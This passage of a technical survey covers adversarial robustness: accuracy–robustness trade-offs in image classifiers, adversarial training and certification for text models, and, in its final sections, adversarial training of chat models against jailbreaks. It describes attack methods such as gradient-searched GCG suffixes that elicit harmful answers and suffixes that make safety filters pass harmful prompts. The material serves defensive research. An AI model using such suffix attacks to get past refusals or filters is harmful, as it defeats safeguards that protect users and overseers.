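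Researchers have since extended DRO to other stages of language model development. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) uses an f-divergence ball to choose prompts that still work when the evaluation data shift. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies DRO to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to training reasoning models. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* uses group DRO to set the domain mixture when one model learns from several teachers, and adds robust statistics because noisy losses make the weights unstable. To defend against jailbreaks, WARDEN applies the KL dual to adversarial training, while Distributional Adversarial Training samples new prompts, which reweighting alone can't provide.

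## The price on clean data and the limits of the budget

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Papers on robust training seldom report how many more, because they usually compare a new robust network with earlier robust ones. Bunzel looked up the accuracy of ordinary models for comparison with all 186 robust models in the RobustBench survey.

### The measured gap

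The table gives the average clean accuracy of the robust models in each group and how many percentage points lower it is than that of ordinary models.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models' clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
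| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

(Captions in the same paper give some conflicting figures, such as a ceiling of 64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. That can't be right when the average is 87.49%.)

The gap to the best ordinary model includes differences in architecture and training recipe, so the matched comparison better measures how much robust training lowers ordinary accuracy. It is still rough, because 94 of the 184 matched models have only a proxy, a related network with a published ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, only 10 of the 38 matches are exact.

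Two of Bunzel's choices probably make the matched gap too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group used extra training data, which would have helped their ordinary counterparts too. On ImageNet, many of the figures for ordinary models come from the original training recipes, although improved recipes exist.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, robust models averaged 62.56% in 2019, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time, and 77.35% in 2024, about 14 points below. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models in the ℓ∞ group average 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

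Whether such a gap is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. If we assume that the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. A developer for whom an attacker's success costs far more than an ordinary mistake would switch much earlier. (In chat models, the comparable cost is over-refusal.)

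### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task in which no classifier can avoid the trade-off. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features, say 10,000, are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

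The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of these features shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01 while the mean stays at 0.03y. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls at least three standard deviations from its mean toward the wrong label, so this classifier has 99.87% clean accuracy.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. Shifting every weak feature against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

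Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for the data distribution they studied, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%.

If an input from class +1 has a strong feature of +1, its weak features have a mean of −0.03 after the attack. An unaltered input from class −1 has the same distribution when its strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so it must give both the same label. This kind of input makes up 95% of the attacked data but only 5% of the clean data. Labelling it +1 therefore gains 19 correct answers under attack for every mistake on clean data.

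The argument holds however the classifier was trained, so more data would not help. In experiments on real images, too, larger training sets did not eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few MNIST training images, presumably because the altered images served as additional examples, but with more images the robust networks were less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones.

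### Non-robust features

The task is artificial, so its relevance depends on whether photographs contain anything like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of +1 and −1, it is useful if

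E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it keeps a positive correlation with the label under the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Nothing in ordinary training discourages a model from using such features, since they lower the loss as well as any others do.

To test whether networks can learn from the features that adversarial attacks exploit, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 image, picked a new class at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then stored it under the new label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained on this set, with no attack during training, had 63.3% accuracy on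 the original, correctly labelled test images.

A second version gave all images of one class the same wrong label. A network that learned what people see in these pictures would get nearly every test image wrong. Accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the network must have learned patterns from the tiny perturbations that are also present in ordinary photographs.

This also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred adversarial examples.

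Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some from which a network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

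The experiments show that ordinary networks use fragile but informative patterns that they could lose, but not that a network needs those patterns to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a similar task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it.

### Whether images force the trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classifiers of photographs need not trade accuracy for robustness. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the perturbation budget of 0.031. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094 after they removed three faulty images.

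If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust up to r. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. Yang and colleagues concluded from this that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

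The theorem is correct, but constructing the rule requires knowing every image that each class could contain, including those nobody has photographed. The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they look. If we drew 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' task, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the budget of 0.06, because two random lists of 10,000 numbers nearly always differ a lot somewhere. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the task provably has a trade-off. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the task's full distribution is not separated, but a finite sample can't reveal this.

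A CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had 99.84% clean accuracy on its training images and about 93% under a 10-step PGD attack. On test images, these figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%. The network was therefore flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but this did not generalise to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

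If robust networks lose clean accuracy because they generalise poorly, methods that improve generalisation should recover some of it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN with TRADES at β = 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so more than half of the gap remained. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by less than a point, to 86.43%, and the ordinary network was still 7 points ahead.

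Extra data should help for the same reason. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proved that, in linear regression without noise, robust training on additional examples labelled by an ordinary model eliminates the trade-off. This setting is much simpler than classifying photographs, but the result shows that limited data alone can cause a trade-off.

Recent theory gives some support to both sides. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the most accurate possible decision boundary between two classes with the one that minimises worst-case error. If the classifier may take any shape and the data meet certain smoothness conditions, the two boundaries lie within a constant times √ε of each other, or a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, so the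 loss of clean accuracy vanishes as the budget ε shrinks. But the paper's guarantee for finite training sets requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values. For 32 by 32 colour images at ε = 8/255, the required number of examples has thousands of digits.

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy at every positive budget ε, even when the reduction shrinks with ε. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer that separates overlapping clouds of points. Outside a special case, the reduction persists even with unlimited data.

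For photographs, human performance is the best evidence that accuracy and robustness can go together. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates from a small test that humans label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 74% for the paper's best network. Most of the current shortfall in robustness at 8/255 therefore probably comes from training methods and data rather than an inherent limit in the images. But the paper also estimates that reaching the human level with existing methods, even with unlimited data, would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

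### Outside the budget

A developer who gives up clean accuracy gains robustness within one perturbation set. A certificate at ε = 2/255 gives no guarantee at 3/255, a difference of one grey level per value, though the image may well be safe there. For an image with 3,072 values, the perturbation set at 2/255 has about one part in 10⁵⁴¹ of the volume of the set at 3/255.

Networks that limit how fast their scores can change, such as SortNet, give a separate radius for each image. SortNet's label stays the same for changes smaller than half the margin, so a margin of 0.03 guarantees robustness only up to about 3.8/255.

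Adversarial robustness can end abruptly beyond the perturbation size used in training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that an MNIST network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that their MNIST network applied thresholds to pixel values, since a slightly larger change can push pixels across those thresholds.

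A proof for one norm does imply something about the others, but usually not much. For a 32 by 32 colour image, geometry alone gives these limits:

| Proved budget | Guaranteed in ℓ∞ | Guaranteed in ℓ2 | Guaranteed in ℓ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

Networks can do better than these limits in practice. In Tramèr and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks was among the most robust to ℓ0 attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. Training doesn't guarantee this extra robustness, so researchers have to measure it for each network.

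A developer who wants robustness under several norms can train against all of them. For each image, the training loop runs one attack per norm and updates the network on whichever result has the highest loss, or on all of them. With three norms and ten attack steps each, this takes about 31 gradient computations per image instead of 11. The inner maximum now covers the union of three balls, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as for any one of them. The union still leaves out some combined changes, since an image may be outside all three balls if an attacker shifts every value by 8/255 and then repaints one pixel.

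Patches, rotations and corruptions such as blur or fog generally fall outside the usual perturbation budgets. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change 75 color values by the full range from 0 to 1. The Euclidean length of that change can reach 8.7, more than 17 times the usual ℓ2 budget.

A network may still classify images correctly when changes exceed the budget. For example, it may handle random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 well, although the noise has a length of about 5.5. But these changes need separate tests, because high accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't show that a network can withstand them. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that defending against one class of attacks sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others.

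### Budgets that change the right answer

Raising ε until it covers everything of concern creates a different problem. Once ε is large enough for a perturbation to turn a 3 into a 5, the robust objective trains the network to keep labeling the image a 3. Tramèr and colleagues study these invariance errors, in which the model's prediction stays the same even though the correct label has changed.

They made such images by moving a digit, within the budget, towards the most similar training image of another class. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The changes succeeded for 21 of 100 digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and for 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand at 0.4, 88% of the changes succeeded.

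One of the tested networks had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits, in line with its certificate. The proof was valid, but the alterations had changed the correct label of many digits, so the network agreed with people on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones.

Robust training made these errors more common. On the images perturbed at ε = 0.3 that people now labeled differently, an undefended network predicted the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at the same budget never did. Agreement with the new labels fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

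Clean test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a dataset can contain shortcuts that are too robust. Suppose the true class is the sign of a feature that is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, +1 or −1, almost always agrees with the class in a tidy dataset, but hardly at all elsewhere. With ε = 0.99, an attacker can reverse the first feature but not the second, so robust training relies on the second. The network then scores well on the dataset, with and without attacks, while ignoring the feature that defines the class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is such a shortcut for recognising an 8.

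Tramèr and colleagues tried to block such shortcuts by also rotating and shifting the digits during training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but at large budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

The problem also affects photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite attempts to train CIFAR-10 networks at 32/255, although others had shown that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about the class. The human labelling test suggests that even the standard 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, so a network with robust accuracy well above 90% would have to ignore some changes that people can see.

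A better measure of distance would not fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because it would let us label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Developers therefore have to use an imperfect measure and show people images changed as much as the budget allows, to check that the original labels still fit.

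## Robust training and certification for text classifiers

Text consists of tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker must replace whole tokens and cannot make arbitrarily small changes as they could to a photograph. Replacing a single token can also change the correct label, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. Text therefore has no direct counterpart to the norm ball, within which image researchers assume that the label stays the same.

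### Searching among sentences

A language network turns each token into an embedding, a vector that stands for the token inside the network, and we can compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to that vector. If an attacker replaces a word with vector e by a word with vector e′, the linear approximation behind FGSM gives

change in loss ≈ g·(e′ − e)

One gradient computation can rank every replacement this way, but the estimates can be badly wrong because the replacement may be far from the current word in embedding space. Suppose the embedding is a single number e, the loss is e − e²/2, the current word is at 0 and the replacement is at 3. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated change in loss is +3, but the actual change is −1.5. PGD would recompute the gradient along the way, but the points between two words don't correspond to any text. An attacker can use gradients to shortlist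 replacements, but then has to run the model on the resulting sentences.

The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. A sentence with eight replaceable words and five alternatives for each has 6⁸ versions, or about 1.7 million. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed replacements throughout film reviews from IMDB, a standard dataset labelled positive or negative. The median review had 10³¹ versions, which would take about 300 trillion years to check at a billion per second.

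### Three kinds of perturbation set

Researchers have mostly tried character edits, synonym lists and embedding balls.

Character edits imitate typing errors. In a text of 200 letters, there are 5,000 ways to replace one letter and about 12 million ways to replace two. People can usually read through a typo, but some edits produce a different word, such as "now" instead of "not".

Synonym lists specify the allowed replacements for each word. Jia and colleagues took up to eight nearest neighbours of each word in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. They then removed replacements that made the text much less likely according to a language model. Their examples include replacing "best" with "better" and "made" with "delivered". Automatic rules like these can allow unsuitable replacements, because a word's meaning depends on its context. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*,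 doubted that anyone could construct replacements that preserve the label without human checks.

An embedding ball contains every vector within a distance ε of the original embeddings. It allows the continuous search used on images, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any text.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training to a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. They join the embeddings of all the words into one long vector s and take a single gradient step of length ε:

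r = ε·g/‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛL(θ, s, y)

Training then minimises the loss at s plus the loss at s + r. The network could make a perturbation of length ε insignificant by learning embeddings with very large norms. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues subtract the mean embedding and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, weighting words by frequency in both calculations.

They also tested virtual adversarial training, which penalises the KL divergence between the predictions at s and s + r. Like the second term of TRADES, this penalty doesn't need labels, so the network can also train on unlabelled reviews.

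FreeLB applies several PGD steps when developers fine-tune a pretrained model for a particular task. Ordinary PGD training updates the parameters only on the final perturbation. FreeLB also uses the points along the way:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α·gₜ/‖gₜ‖ )

θ ← θ − τ · (1/K) · Σ ∇θ L(θ, X + δₜ, y), summed over t = 0, …, K − 1

Here X holds the embeddings, gₜ is the loss gradient with respect to δₜ, and τ is the learning rate. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and δₜ, so a weight update takes K passes, compared with K + 1 for PGD training and one for ordinary training. FreeLB doesn't normalise the embeddings, so ε has to suit their scale in the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues also found that dropout should switch off the same units at every step, since otherwise each step attacks a slightly different network.

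Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

λ · max over ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of [ KL(p(x̃) ‖ p(x)) + KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)) ]

Here x is the clean embeddings and x̃ is the perturbed ones. This is the TRADES penalty with the divergence taken in both directions. Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001 and take one step of size 100ε. After projection, any coordinate whose gradient is more than a few percent of the largest ends up at the edge of the ball, so the result is close to an FGSM step. SMART also penalises large changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next.

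The table compares each method with ordinary training on unaltered text. BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained language models, and GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks. In two of these, RTE and MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Model and test | Ordinary training | With the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, Miyato and colleagues | Recurrent network, IMDB | 92.61% | 93.79% |
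| Virtual adversarial, Miyato and colleagues | Recurrent network, IMDB | 92.61% | 94.09% |
| Virtual adversarial, Miyato and colleagues | Recurrent network, Rotten Tomatoes | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| FreeLB | BERT-base, GLUE score | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| FreeLB | RoBERTa-large (seven models combined), GLUE score | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SMART | BERT-base, MNLI | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| SMART | BERT-base, RTE | 63.5% | 71.2% |

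The RTE result is the most striking, but it doesn't depend on adversarial perturbations. In Jiang and colleagues' ablation, SMART reached 70.8% on RTE without the adversarial penalty and 71.2% with that penalty alone, so either half of the method gives nearly the whole gain. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, where removing it lowered accuracy to 84.8%.

### Why clean accuracy rose

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but it mostly raised clean accuracy in these text experiments. Miyato and colleagues proposed their method as a regulariser, not a defence, because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. Pretrained models overfit easily on small tasks such as RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, and penalising sudden changes in the output limits this. Adversarial training also raised clean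 accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' MNIST experiments with few training images.

The direction of the perturbation also matters. Adding random noise to the embeddings of labelled IMDB reviews reduced the error rate only from 7.39% to 7.20%, while adversarial perturbations reduced it to 6.21%. After ordinary training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words occur in similar sentences, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth.

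Virtual adversarial training worsened results on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short snippets from film reviews. Miyato and colleagues suggest that the penalty on millions of unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones, so the network learned to keep its predictions stable rather than make them correct.

An attacker who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text only if the ball of allowed perturbations contains the vectors of the words that the text attacker would use. Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding attacker as strictly stronger because it can make changes that no text edit produces, but the ball may contain none of those vectors. On IMDB, an ε of 5 worked well for Miyato and colleagues. Their normalised embeddings have 256 coordinates with a variance of 1, so a typical word vector has a length of about 16. At that length, the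 nearest neighbour of "great" is about 9 away by their measurements. Even if an attacker applied the entire perturbation allowed for a review to this one word, they could not turn it into another word. High accuracy within such a ball therefore does not guarantee robustness to synonym substitution.

### Which layer to perturb

Embedding training may still help against word substitutions, but this needs testing. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods under three word-substitution attacks. Each cell below gives BERT's clean accuracy, then its average accuracy under the three attacks. AG News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

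| Training | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.5% / 34.2% | 92.2% / 8.7% | 97.0% / 8.0% |
| ASCC (word substitutions) | 91.6% / 32.1% | 88.5% / 12.9% | 91.5% / 15.8% |
| FreeLB++ (first-layer embeddings) | 95.1% / 47.1% | 93.2% / 32.6% | 95.6% / 10.6% |
| SMAAT (last layer) | 94.6% / 73.5% | 92.2% / 67.4% | 97.0% / 75.9% |

FreeLB++, a later version of FreeLB, helped considerably on IMDB but barely on Yelp. ASCC trains more directly against word substitutions, and it reduced clean accuracy on all three datasets.

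SMAAT, a method by Altinisik and colleagues, builds on an idea found in Tanay and Griffin's work on images, that real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. They apply this idea to the vectors inside a network and estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe those vectors. When this number is small relative to the layer's width, a perturbation is more likely to leave the surface. They argue that training on points off the surface improves robustness, while training on points near it works more like adding data and improves clean accuracy.

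The layer with the lowest relative dimension depends on the type of model. It was the last layer in BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders, models that read a whole text and summarise it for tasks such as classification. It was the first layer in three vision models and in three decoders, which generate text token by token. This could explain the difference between images and text, since perturbing the first layer of an encoder mostly produces points near the surface.

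For encoders, SMAAT freezes the earlier layers, perturbs the single vector that summarises the text, and trains only the classifier that takes this vector as input. Because the attack steps don't pass through the whole network, training takes a quarter to a third as long as standard adversarial training. When Altinisik and colleagues applied the perturbation at different layers of BERT on Yelp, perturbing deeper layers made the model more robust and hardly changed its clean accuracy.

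The gains are surprisingly large for a method that leaves the encoder untouched. Word-substitution attacks usually choose replacements based on changes in the model's confidence, so a classifier whose confidence hardly changes could make the search fail without being robust, much as rescaled scores make PGD fail. Altinisik and colleagues list adaptive attacks among their tests, and these are better evidence than the averages in the table.

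They also trained encoders as safety filters, which classify prompts to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. The attack used gradients to find a suffix that makes the filter classify a harmful prompt as harmless. On one dataset, the share of attacked prompts that a BERT filter caught rose from 0% to 100%. On another, it rose from 26.4% to only 51.6%, although a RoBERTa filter reached 96.8%. For decoders, the claim is based on measured dimensions, not on training decoders at different layers. SMAAT would choose the first layer of a decoder, which makes it the same as standard adversarial training.

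### Interval bounds over synonym lists

Jia and colleagues adapted interval bound propagation to prove robustness to every allowed word substitution. The method computes upper and lower limits on each unit's value, layer by layer. For each word, they take the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and all its allowed replacements. The boxes for different words are independent, so one pass through the network covers all 10³¹ versions of a review.

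A box can be much larger than the set of words inside it. Suppose three synonyms have the vectors (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The box runs from 0 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 3 in the second, so it includes points such as (2, 1) and (0, 3) that match none of the words. If the next layer subtracts the first coordinate from the second, the result is 1 for all three words but ranges from −1 to 3 over the box.

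Jia and colleagues reduce this error by passing the pretrained vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the box. In the example, a layer that outputs the sum and difference of the coordinates gives (1, 1), (3, 1) and (5, 1), so the box shrinks to a line. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang and colleagues (2019) instead represent the allowed character or synonym changes as a simplex, a shape whose corners are altered inputs, and compute the bounds over those corners.

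Jia and colleagues trained with Gowal and colleagues' mixed loss and gradual schedule, replacing the norm ball with the word boxes. Their IMDB model had 75% accuracy under a word-substitution attack, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on randomly altered reviews. On SNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding accuracies were 75%, 41% and 71%. Training on random alterations probably did better on SNLI because the attacker could change only one short sentence, so there were fewer combinations to cover.

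These are accuracies under attack, so the models' certified accuracy can't be higher than 75%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp for a different method, each about 7 points above the next best. These figures depend on the set of allowed substitutions, so comparing them across papers is risky.

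The loss of clean accuracy varies widely. Huang and colleagues report that their verifiable models had accuracy comparable to ordinary ones on unaltered text. For SAFER, which takes a vote over random synonym substitutions, the 2022 paper shows clean accuracy falling from 96% to 82% as robustness increases. Interval bounds also reduce accuracy indirectly, because they work only on shallow networks. The same paper reports that they gave no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth.

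### Bounding a transformer

BERT is a transformer, a network built around attention layers. For every pair of tokens, an attention layer computes a score as the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of value vectors.

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain quantities by each other. If a query coordinate and a key coordinate both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two coordinates as independent and gives −1 to 1. Softmax loosens the bounds further. If two tokens each have a score between −2 and 2, the intervals allow either attention weight to be anything from 0.02 to 0.98. The upper limits add up to 1.96, although the weights always add up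 to 1. The layer then multiplies these weights by the uncertain values, and the next layer starts from even wider intervals.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi and colleagues (2020) bound each quantity by linear functions of the input, as CROWN does, which preserves some of these dependencies. They bound a product qk between two planes. For example, if q and k both lie between 0 and 2, the upper plane is 2q and the lower plane is 0. They derive similar bounds for the exponentials in softmax, their sum and the weighted sum of values. For later layers, they work backwards to the nearest attention layer, then substitute the linear bounds already computed there to get bounds in terms of the input.

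The upper plane 2q is exact at q = 0 but gives 4 at q = 2 and k = 0, where the product is zero. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that the plane 2k is also valid and is exact at that point. Any mixture (1 − α)·2q + α·2k is valid too. Setting α = 1/2 gives q + k, which is at most 2 too high, while either plane alone can be 4 too high. Their method adjusts α for each product by gradient descent until it proves the classification or runs out of steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) instead tightened the bounds on the softmax step, and verified significantly more inputs on small attention networks that classify digits and sentiment.

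Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers on 140 verification tasks each and measured the largest ε each method could certify. On one-layer models, their method did about as well as Shi and colleagues' or slightly better. On six-layer models, the certified ε was up to 3.6 times as large, because small improvements at each layer accumulate.

Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage, and they used the 2020 method as their state-of-the-art baseline. Their largest models have six layers, and their standard models use a simplified normalisation step. Each proof covers changes to a single word within an ℓ1 ball around its embedding, so it covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside that ball. Jia and colleagues' proofs cover every listed substitution in every position at once, but only for much shallower networks.

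## Adversarial training of large language models

Developers mostly use adversarial training on chatbots to protect them against jailbreaks, and this changes the goal. A text classifier should keep its label when an attacker changes some words. A chatbot should never give harmful content, whichever prompt triggers it, a goal that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call output safety. A user can write anything, so nothing restricts an attacker to small changes. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) give an objective that amounts to

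min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of P(the model complies with x, given x′) ]

where x is a harmful request and A(x) is the set of prompts that the attacker can construct from it.

The right response is the same for every prompt in A(x) because, by definition, the underlying request is still harmful. Image researchers had to assume that perturbations left the correct label unchanged, and this assumption failed at large perturbation budgets. However, the objective does not include harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything achieves a perfect score. Practical methods therefore need some way to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

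A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An attacker can therefore pick one harmful answer and search for a prompt that makes it more likely. Image classification researchers call this a targeted attack.

### Training on searched suffixes

In 2024, Mazeika and others introduced R2D2, which applies the PGD training loop to tokens. It attacks the current model with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a search that uses gradients to find a suffix for the prompt, and then trains the model to refuse the prompt with that suffix. A full GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2 saves computation by keeping its suffixes between updates and improving them only occasionally.

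Adversarial training of large language models still takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example. On one graphics card, a single update on a batch of 256 examples took 26 minutes.

They also found that earlier tests had missed how often R2D2 refuses harmless requests. Chat models expect a template, a set of markers that show which text came from the user. The earlier tests had used the template to measure safety but not usefulness, although a real chatbot can't switch it off for harmless questions. With the template, R2D2 often refused simple requests written in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones, such as a request for a story.

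### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues' own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings of the prompt instead of searching for tokens. For each harmful prompt, it takes ten signed gradient steps that make a harmful answer more likely, and no token's embedding may move by more than ε. It then updates the model on this loss:

−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ) − log p(a | u)

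Here x is the harmful prompt, δ the perturbation, r a refusal and h the harmful answer. The prompt u is harmless and a is a good answer to it. The towards term, −log p(r | x + δ), rewards the refusal. The away term, log p(h | x + δ), penalises the harmful answer, and the utility term, −log p(a | u), keeps the model useful.

Suppose that under attack the refusal has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5. The towards term is 1.61 and the away term −0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the terms fall to 0.11 and −4.61. The away term has no lower limit and falls by 2.3 each time the harmful answer becomes ten times less likely, long after further reductions have stopped mattering. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore multiply the gradient of either term by 0.001 once that term passes a chosen value.

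CAT needs 20 passes for each adversarial example, and an update on a batch of 64 took 3.2 seconds. By the paper's own counts, the whole of R2D2's training used about 708 times as many passes as CAT's. (The paper gives a factor of 299, which fits the other method it introduces, CAPO.)

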